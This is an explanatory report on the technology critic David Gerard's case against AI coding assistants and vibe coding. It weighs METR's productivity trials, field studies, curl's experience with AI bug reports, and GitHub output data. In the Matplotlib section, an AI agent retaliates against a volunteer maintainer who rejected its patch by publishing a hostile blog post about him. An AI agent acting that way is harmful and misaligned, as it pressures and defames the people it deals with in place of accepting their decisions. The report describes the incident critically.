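# David Gerard's skepticism of AI coding assistants and vibe coding

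## Who is David Gerard, and what does he say about AI coding?

David Gerard is an Australian systems administrator and technology critic who writes *Pivot to AI*, a newsletter, video series and podcast that mocks the AI industry's claims. He was born in Perth in 1967, lives in Greater London, and has volunteered on Wikipedia since its early years. Systems administrators keep an organisation's computers and software running. This is a different job from writing software, but it lets them see the problems bad software causes.

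Gerard made his name as a critic of cryptocurrency. In *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), he criticized bitcoin's energy use, the many hacks of cryptocurrency exchanges, and "smart contracts", programs that run on a blockchain and that he described as neither smart nor legal contracts. He also presented evidence that, despite its advocates' promises, bitcoin had not avoided the kinds of misconduct seen at ordinary banks or lifted people out of poverty. Reviewers in *The New York Review of Books* and at the London School of Economics praised the book. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covers Facebook's plan for a digital currency, which it never launched, and central banks' reaction to the plan.

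*Pivot to AI* came out of that work. The host of 1/200, a New Zealand podcast, explains in the notes to the interview *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash* that crypto's promoters moved on to AI and Gerard followed them. In October 2024 the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian introduced him as the newsletter's co-editor. By the time of their next conversation, *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (Stilgherrian, February 2026), the newsletter also came out as a video essay and a podcast. Gerard now makes a video of about five minutes every weekday, and he has treated this as his work since losing his job in technology. This account of his views relies on interviews and on other people's quotations of his posts, not on the posts themselves.

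### Coding assistants, vibe coding and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and code. An AI coding assistant uses an LLM to suggest, write or edit code while a programmer directs it. Vibe coding means having an LLM write software and judging the software by whether it seems to work, without reading the code.

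Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, coined that last term in a February 2025 post. He described talking to an LLM-based editor, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting in error messages without comment, which usually fixed the errors. When the LLM could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

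Within weeks people were using the term for any code that an LLM had helped to write. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger with some 25 years of experience, objected to that in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He distinguishes the two by whether a person has read and understood the code. If an LLM writes every line and a programmer then reviews it, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, he counts that as ordinary software development. He recommends vibe coding too, but for projects where a bug can do little harm, and he tells beginners to be very careful with passwords, private data and any service that bills by use.

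The distinction matters for everything Gerard argues because evidence about one practice does not apply to the other. For example, if a beginner releases a web app without reading its code and it leaks users' passwords, the leak is not evidence about the work of a professional who checks each change.

Tools have since made the line between vibe coding and other AI-assisted programming harder to maintain. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison, 2026) describes coding agents that can run the code they write, test it and try again without a person steering each turn. A few months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison admitted that he had stopped reviewing every line himself, even in software meant for real use. He compares himself to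 a manager who relies on another team's image-resizing service and opens its code only when something breaks. But he recognizes that, unlike a team, an agent has no reputation to lose, and that each time unread code turns out fine he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. So by 2026 one of the most careful advocates of AI-assisted programming was closer to vibe coding than his own definition allowed, a discovery he called upsetting.

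### The case in outline

Gerard makes three main claims against AI coding. The first is that the tools don't deliver the productivity their makers promise. A 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, supports him on this, finding that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed AI tools. His second claim is that there is no sign of the good code that boosters say LLMs produce, which should be turning up in open-source projects, where anyone can look. The third is that agents cannot do the jobs that companies sell them to do. His example in early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people connect to their own email and accounts. He could not name "a single aspect" of it that was a good idea.

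Some of these claims could be true and others false. A tool could slow an expert down on familiar code and still let the same expert attempt something new. According to The Decoder, Karpathy says he now takes on projects that were not worth the effort before, and code he previously lacked the knowledge to write. Timing a programmer on a fixed task would not measure that benefit. Companies could also have large amounts of good AI-written code that they don't publish. And an agent that mismanages an inbox may still be able to write and test a function, because a test clearly shows when the code fails, while an inbox mostly provides no such signal.

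Gerard connects the three into a single case by explaining why so many people believe otherwise. His explanation is partly about money and partly about judgement.

### Venture capital and the comparison with crypto

Gerard thinks AI is more a financial story than a technical one. The hosts of 1/200 and of Stupid Sexy Privacy, a podcast about personal data, both say he believes that venture capital has inflated AI as it inflated crypto, and that the whole thing is a scam. He does not apply this to everything called AI. The 1/200 summary distinguishes LLMs from related technology, and he specifically considers the biggest companies' LLM businesses unviable.

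He explained the mechanism in most detail in Better Offline's *Hater Season* (2026), an interview with the technology critic Ed Zitron. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young private companies and hope to sell them later for much more. Until then, the stakes don't trade on a stock market, so their value on paper is whatever the latest round of investment implies. Zitron and Gerard give the example of SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. By their figures, it put somewhat over $20 billion in cash into OpenAI for a stake valued at $41.5 billion, and its own share price rose. Gerard argues that the participants are passing around book entries instead of dollars, and that each has a reason to keep the entries growing until someone else buys. He adds that PitchBook, the industry's own news service, reports that investors are struggling to sell.

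This is a plausible account of how a bubble inflates. Investors do value private holdings by the latest funding round, and a paper gain is worth nothing until a buyer appears. It is a much weaker argument about code. A crypto speculator depends on finding a later buyer, so if the finance is unsound, the token may have little value left. But whether a program can sort invoices doesn't depend on who paid for the model that wrote it. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, and the trains still ran. The finance does affect coding through price. If investors' money is keeping prices below cost, a tool that is worth having today might not be worth its full price later.

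Gerard told Zitron that market forces would have ended the AI boom by the end of 2024, and that it has lasted because a scam outlives what market forces would allow. He could be right, but on this reasoning both a collapse and the absence of one would confirm his theory. The boom's survival therefore can't count either way, and readers need other evidence to judge whether the tools work.

### Whether enthusiasts can tell good output from bad

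Gerard also gave Better Offline a blunter explanation, which is that AI enthusiasts cannot tell good output from bad and do not believe anyone else can. As an example, he described a manager who tells an employee to run a piece of writing through a chatbot. When the result is bland and full of obvious errors, the manager says the employee can just fix the errors. Gerard would rather have the work done properly in the first place.

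Unlike prose, code can be run to see whether it fails, which helps the enthusiasts' case. But a program can pass every test its author thought of and still be insecure, or so tangled that nobody can change it later. Gerard's charge is close to true by definition for vibe coding in the strict sense, because people who never read the code can judge only its behaviour.

In October 2025 Willison described a mistake of his own. Working on his phone, he had asked a coding agent to make an old line-counting program, written in the language Perl, run inside a web page. The result seemed to work and he put it online without reviewing it. When he looked properly, he found that the agent had given up on the original program and rewritten it in another language, JavaScript. Getting what he had asked for then took about an hour of his attention. The example partly supports Gerard, since an experienced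 enthusiast mistook bad output for good, but Willison also caught the mistake, fixed it and told everyone.

By May 2026 Willison had gone further. He wrote that in half an hour he could now produce a project with a hundred commits, attractive documentation and thorough tests, and that it would look identical to one somebody had laboured over. He could not tell by looking whether it was as good, even when the project was his own. Gerard says something similar, but he treats this difficulty as a reason to discount the enthusiasts' reports altogether, while Willison now asks whether anyone has used the software daily for a couple of weeks.

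### Testimony from people with a stake

Gerard gives little weight to enthusiasts' praise of AI because he sees them as having poor judgement and a financial stake in the outcome. The clearest example is an exchange about Karpathy in the Better Offline interview. In December 2025 Karpathy had posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and, as Business Today (2025) reported, that AI could make developers ten times more powerful if they learned to use it. In the interview, one speaker scoffs that a man deeply invested in AI would naturally call it huge. This appears to be Zitron, though the machine-made transcript does not label its speakers. Gerard himself says that a security failure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed Karpathy's access keys along with everyone else's. He then agrees with the jibe and extends it to Willison, "totally a neutral observer of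 AI", who gets new models months early and thinks Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet.

Willison does have an interest, and he publishes the details himself. In 2025 OpenAI paid him for a couple of hours spent trying GPT-5 on camera before its release. Microsoft paid for a flight, a hotel and some dinners, Nvidia sent him a computer to review, and Anthropic gave him a weekend's early use of a coding product. Since February 2026 he has also run weekly sponsorships on his blog, though he says sponsors have no influence over what he writes and nobody pays him to cover particular subjects. "Months" looks like an exaggeration, because the head starts that can be worked out from his 2025 disclosures were days or about two weeks.

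Gerard could make this point more strongly. Companies choose whom to invite (OpenAI picked five developers for that GPT-5 session) and have little reason to invite someone who will sneer at the product. So the early reviews as a group will probably lean favourable, even if every reviewer is honest and discloses the arrangement.

Still, an interest is a reason to check a claim, not a refutation of it, and Gerard's two examples don't match what his sarcasm suggests. Willison (2026) does open *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* by calling OpenClaw the hottest project in AI. A paragraph later, though, he names it as the software he thinks most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle lost in 1986. His reason is prompt injection, text hidden in the material an LLM reads that the model mistakes for instructions, which is also Gerard's chief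 complaint about OpenClaw. Willison had not been brave enough to install it. He also told a reporter that most of what the agents were posting on Moltbook was "complete slop". One would not expect these criticisms from someone who gave favorable opinions in return for early access.

Karpathy's record is more mixed. According to The Decoder, he was dismissing AI agents as useless in October 2025, and he changed his mind only after using the versions available that December. In a later post quoted by Willison, he said coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and basically had since. His history with OpenAI was the same in October, so it can't by itself explain opposite verdicts three months apart. But he also called Moltbook the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, and according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots he was quoting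 turned out to be fake. Gerard's suspicion would have helped a reader there. Karpathy was describing his own daily work when he assessed coding agents, but he was passing on other people's screenshots when he praised Moltbook, and discounting all claims by interested parties ignores that difference.

The same rule has to apply to Gerard. He earns his living from *Pivot to AI*, whose audience comes to hear that the bubble is about to burst. That doesn't refute him, just as a free flight doesn't refute Willison. Neither man's income affects how long a programmer takes to do a task with or without an AI tool, which a trial can measure.

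## Do AI tools make programmers faster?

In the title of his July 2025 article on the METR trial, Gerard wrote that AI coders think they are 20% faster but are 19% slower. That summarizes the trial accurately, but the trial is weaker evidence about AI coding tools in general, because METR tested one kind of programmer on one kind of project, with tools that are now several generations old. When METR tried again with newer tools, it got a different and much less certain result.

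### The 2025 METR trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who already contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR, which ran the study, paid them $150 an hour.

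For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, to 76 minutes. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, to 80 minutes. With AI, such a task actually took about 119 minutes. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer, so anything from 102 to 139 minutes fits the data reasonably well. The evidence that AI failed to speed these developers up is therefore fairly good, but the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain.

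The 19% is not a plain average. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, but the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is noise. F stands in for difficulty, so β is the effect of allowing AI on tasks that looked equally hard beforehand. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks take about 1.19 times as long when AI is allowed.

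The developers timed themselves, but on the tasks where METR could compare their times with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' own figures. Their forecasts for individual tasks were also decent, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The developers could time their work and tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time.

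In its progress report for summer 2025, METR (2025) calls tracking how much AI tools speed up AI research a "top priority". It worries that AI could accelerate its own development before anyone knows how to handle the results safely, a concern of the AI safety community that Gerard criticises. In a separate post on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and that humanity is unprepared for it. They considered playing down the slowdown and leading with the developers' misjudgement, which was statistically firmer and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. They headlined the slowdown anyway because they had measured it and trusted the measurement. Gerard discounts praise from people who have reason to want AI to succeed. By the same standard, the slowdown deserves extra weight, because METR had expected a speedup and was not seeking evidence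 against AI.

### Why the tools slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other ten. They call this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to split in so many ways.

Most of the five likely causes of the slowdown relate to experts working on code they knew very well. AI slowed the developers more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced. It seemed to help with unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, estimated that AI had saved him three hours. The projects were also big and old, with many unwritten rules. For example, a maintainer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model doesn't have that information. The AI's output was also unreliable.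 Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up what it wrote.

The remaining cause is over-optimism, which explains why a slowdown was possible. Developers didn't have to use AI and could have stopped if they noticed it wasting their time, but they mostly didn't notice.

Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, has described doing 19 pieces of work over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. Cursor's agent repeatedly failed to match the style of the existing tests, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to check everything and rewrite his instructions. Google's Gemini produced a constant that is not in the web standard, and its replies defended the constant when he objected. A batch of tests he had expected to take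 an hour took more than four hours. He said that getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game and was more fun than typing it out, "but I don't think it was faster". On the tasks without AI, he just wrote code he knew how to write.

The best-known objection is that the developers were still learning the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Willison's view that the trial mainly captured people losing time on a steep learning curve. Quentin Anthony's results seemed to support this. He appeared to be the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and AI sped him up. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. Including him reduces the estimated speedup for the experienced group from about 25% to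 about zero. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over anyone's first 50 hours. Denicola doubts the objection too, because he thinks the agent was not hard to learn. The objection may still be right, since two people can't settle what happens after hundreds of hours of practice, but the trial gives it little support.

Becker and colleagues expected that AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects and unfamiliar code. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or that later models would fail to help the same developers on these projects. The 19% figure comes from Claude 3.7 in a setting that suited it badly, so it does not establish the general effect of AI coding tools in late 2026.

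### METR tries again

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. By these estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take the new recruits 96 minutes with it and the returning developers 82, well below the 119 minutes estimated from the first trial.

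METR does not trust these numbers and is changing the experiment's design. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. If these developers are right about where AI helps, the experiment is missing the people and tasks with the most to gain, and the true speedup is larger than measured. METR thinks so and calls its estimate a likely lower bound. But that conclusion relies on developers' beliefs about how much AI helps them, which the first trial showed to be unreliable.

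METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks this made developers more likely to refuse, which would also hide a speedup, but it can't separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of liking AI. Some developers also didn't finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, which would again hide a speedup.

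Timing errors, by contrast, could skew the result either way. A developer can set an agent to work, do something unrelated, and come back when it finishes. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it was, while leaving out the minutes spent checking on the agent makes it look faster. METR doesn't say which way this error runs, but considers it less serious than the missing people and tasks.

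METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. People have both overstated and understated the results of its follow-up study. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

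### Experiments that found a gain

The largest randomized evidence in AI's favour comes from three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, although the results differed considerably between the experiments. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing.

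METR recruited senior developers like these, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both are what one would expect from a tool that helps newcomers but does little for experts working in familiar code.

The studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project's maintainers accept or reject. As Becker and colleagues point out, a developer can raise that count by breaking the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by defining the tasks before randomizing them, but it had 16 developers instead of several thousand. Neither design is clearly better, because the larger one gives a more precise result but measures productivity less directly.

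Laboratory studies have found larger speedups. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) recounts a study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. Becker and colleagues object that this is an unusually easy case because the task was basic and self-contained, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

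Field experiments since then have not settled the matter. Some found no significant change in accepted pull requests and another found a significant rise, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity across the studies they reviewed, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds regardless of context. This counts against Gerard if he is claiming that the tools never help, and also against any vendor who promises every programmer the same boost.

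### Finishing a task without learning from it

Saving time with AI now may also have drawbacks later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers use AI while learning something new. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work, but the company sells one of the most popular coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want the study's result.

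Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports an experiment with 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had a chatbot that could see their code and write the answer on request, and the other group worked without AI. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding bugs.

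How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants handed the whole job over and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, with a score of 39%. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Another four kept asking the AI to fix their bugs and did worst on both counts, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may just reflect better programmers.

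Stilgherrian's links for his February 2026 Gerard episode include a blunt summary of this study, that AI coding bots "make you bad at learning, and don't even speed you up". The claim about learning is fair as an average, but it leaves out the people who used AI and still learned. It is too strong to say that the bots don't speed you up, because the study had so few participants that the researchers could easily have missed a modest speedup, and the people who delegated everything to AI did finish sooner.

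The study also relied on a single quiz taken minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that results in controlled studies vary a lot with how people use the AI, and that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across the population. On the other hand, Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect than the chatbot in this study, because the user does even less. Gerard charges that enthusiasts can't tell good output from bad, and the finding about bugs suggests how that could happen. Someone who has never had to work out why code fails has had less practice at noticing when the AI's code is wrong.

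### Do the tools feel faster because they are addictive?

The gap between felt and measured speed probably persisted after the 2025 trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but that they would never have thought worth building without AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

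Still, the only study METR knows of that has compared believed with measured speed in the same people, on the same measure, is its own trial of 16 developers. They misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure in other groups, or with tools that actually save time.

One explanation for the misjudgement is that the tools are habit-forming. Stilgherrian lists "the addictive nature of chatbots" among the subjects he and Gerard discussed in February 2026. In coding, the idea is that an agent works a bit like a slot machine. Each request might solve the whole problem. Most don't, but the occasional success keeps the user trying and feeling productive.

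Some programmers describe their own experience in much the same way. In comments on the trial quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthony, the participant whom AI did speed up, calls LLMs a "big dopamine shortcut button". He suggests that people may keep pressing it even at a 1% chance of success because the alternative is gruelling, so he sets himself time limits. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* explicitly makes the comparison with gambling and quotes Armin Ronacher, a well-known developer who got "hooked" on Claude, lost sleep, and spent two months building tools, many of which he felt great about and then hardly used.

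These accounts are worth taking seriously, but the trial does not support the idea that addiction makes people misjudge their speed. If it did, people who had not been using the tools in the trial should have judged better. METR asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively, so they were further off than the developers. Many of these experts presumably use chatbots too, but economists are unlikely to be more addicted to Cursor than the developers using it. The developers' own estimate of the saving also fell slightly with use, from 24% before they began to 20% afterwards.

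Simpler explanations fit at least as well. Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work can seem to take less time. METR found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, and suggests that they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Waiting may also distort the sense of time. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls checking social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less during the trial itself. A developer who forgets that extra time will underestimate how long the job took.

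The refusals in METR's second experiment look like better evidence for addiction, but they are ambiguous. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could be dependence or a sensible preference for the faster option. METR's survey, in which the median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, is ambiguous in the same way. To show addiction, researchers would need to find people who try to cut down and fail, or who keep using AI while their work or health suffers. Ronacher's sleepless months nearly fit that description, but METR designed neither experiment to measure this.

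## If AI writes good code, where is it?

Timing programmers doesn't show whether their code is any good. In May 2025, two months before METR published its trial, Gerard proposed a simpler test, which the programmer Les Orchard quotes in *Open Source contributions and AI annoyances*. Gerard wrote that AI boosters claim AI code is up to production quality and human programmers are finished. He asked, "Where's the receipts?", meaning open-source contributions made with AI.

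Gerard argues that if AI coding tools were as useful as claimed, they would leave public traces, and that since few are visible, the claims are inflated. This argument is only as strong as the chance that such traces would be visible, which was fairly low for AI code in 2025. Contributors don't have to disclose that an LLM wrote a patch, and a good AI-written patch looks like any other, so even a careful observer would mostly notice the bad ones full of chatbot prose. Companies also keep most of their code private. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI to when AI tools write most of their code, and someone browsing open-source projects would presumably see none of that code.

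Some projects also refuse AI code. Gerard anticipated this and blamed the users, who in his view don't understand their own incompetence and spam projects with time-wasting garbage. That may well explain the bans, but they also keep out good patches, so the absence of good AI code in those projects isn't evidence that AI can't write it.

Orchard's counterexample was Aider, an open-source coding assistant whose developer says that about 70% of the new code in each release is written with Aider. Orchard hadn't checked the figure, though he thought faking it would be a lot of fuss, and he wondered whether Aider was an exception. The developer of an AI tool has an obvious reason to use it and to advertise doing so. The figure also doesn't measure how much correcting he had to do. But Gerard had asked for open-source code written with AI, and Aider is a working program that Orchard found pretty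 good.

### Junk reports and real bugs at curl

Gerard's example of a project receiving AI spam was curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, would have agreed with Gerard at the time. That same month, in a post that Willison quotes, Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop as a security report. He had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help.

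AI-written submissions to open-source projects got worse before they got better. curl paid rewards for reports of security flaws, so people had chatbots write plausible ones. The useful share of reports fell from 15% to 5%, according to *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026), and Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026. Geerling, who manages over 300 open-source projects, has also seen more junk pull requests on his own. He notes that GitHub, which hosts most open-source work, now lets projects disable pull requests entirely.

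Yet AI was already finding real bugs in curl. In January 2026, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* credited AI code scanners with 200 to 300 merged bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed security holes. curl also uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to review pull requests, and Stenberg thinks the project would merge worse code without the tools.

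Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from general release because it was supposedly so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg called the hype primarily marketing. When someone ran Mythos on curl for him, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. However, the report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms.

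By late May, the problem was the number of reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate, and that the quality was higher than ever. His wife had begun to worry about how many hours he was working. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a release that would fix 22 security holes, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023. He has since said that slop reports have practically disappeared, and that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent.

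The most detailed tally is from November 2026, when Anthropic scanned curl at the project's request and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 identified real problems, although most were trivial and tended to be ones no user had ever run into. The fix suggested in the completely wrong one would have created the hole it described.

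Gerard was right about curl in May 2025 but out of date within a year. However, he had asked for AI-written code, not bug reports. Some of Anthropic's suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. This makes curl strong evidence that AI can read code well, but weaker evidence that it can write code a demanding project will merge.

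Two AI rewrites of curl in the programming language Rust also appeared in autumn 2026. The makers of one say they spent $8,600 on it. By Stenberg's count, their agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. He was amused and not very impressed. The agents had the original code to convert, excellent documentation, and thousands of tests. While they worked, curl's maintainers merged about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. "Writing code once was never the big deal", he wrote. His objection is better than Gerard's, because he accepts that AI can produce the program and asks who will maintain it for the next thirty years.

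### The Matplotlib case

One notorious AI contribution of 2026 was a patch for Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Willison (2026) describes how, in February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request after seeing that it came from an AI agent. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw and called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

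Shambaugh explains the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers. He had also found this speed improvement himself, and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, to give a new programmer an easy way into the project. That effort is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent, so they wouldn't have merged the patch from anyone.

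The case is weak evidence about code quality. Shambaugh rejected the patch because of who had sent it, so the rejection doesn't show that the agent wrote bad code. Matplotlib didn't lose a good contribution to prejudice either, because the idea was Shambaugh's and turned out not to be worth having. The case does support another remark in Gerard's challenge, that the hardest problem in open source is people and how to work with them. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

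It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator later came forward and described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific open-source software. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and mostly left it alone. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. In a follow-up, also in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He notes that the patch, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity.

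### Code written and software shipped

Measuring how much AI code is public takes more than a few projects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools. They compared three generations of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a programmer's own machine, edit files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex run remotely, work on a task unattended and submit a pull request.

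The three economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the following weeks. They used the previous year because they feared that many apparent non-users in the same year were using AI privately, without leaving a trace in public projects, which would make the comparison unreliable. Such hidden use also weakens Gerard's inference.

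Their main measure of coding activity is the commit, a bundle of related changes that a developer saves with a short description. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. With interactive agents as well, the increase was about 140%, and with autonomous agents on top of that, 180%. But the effect shrinks at each step towards finished software. For developers who adopted all three generations, output compared with no AI was:

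| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone had a similar pattern, increasing lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. Interactive agents increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. Suppose AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A while human effort stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

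G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage relies on the earlier stage's output, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that the earlier stage's output is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Stenberg's team ran into this limit in 2026, when AI multiplied the number of incoming reports without adding people who could assess them.

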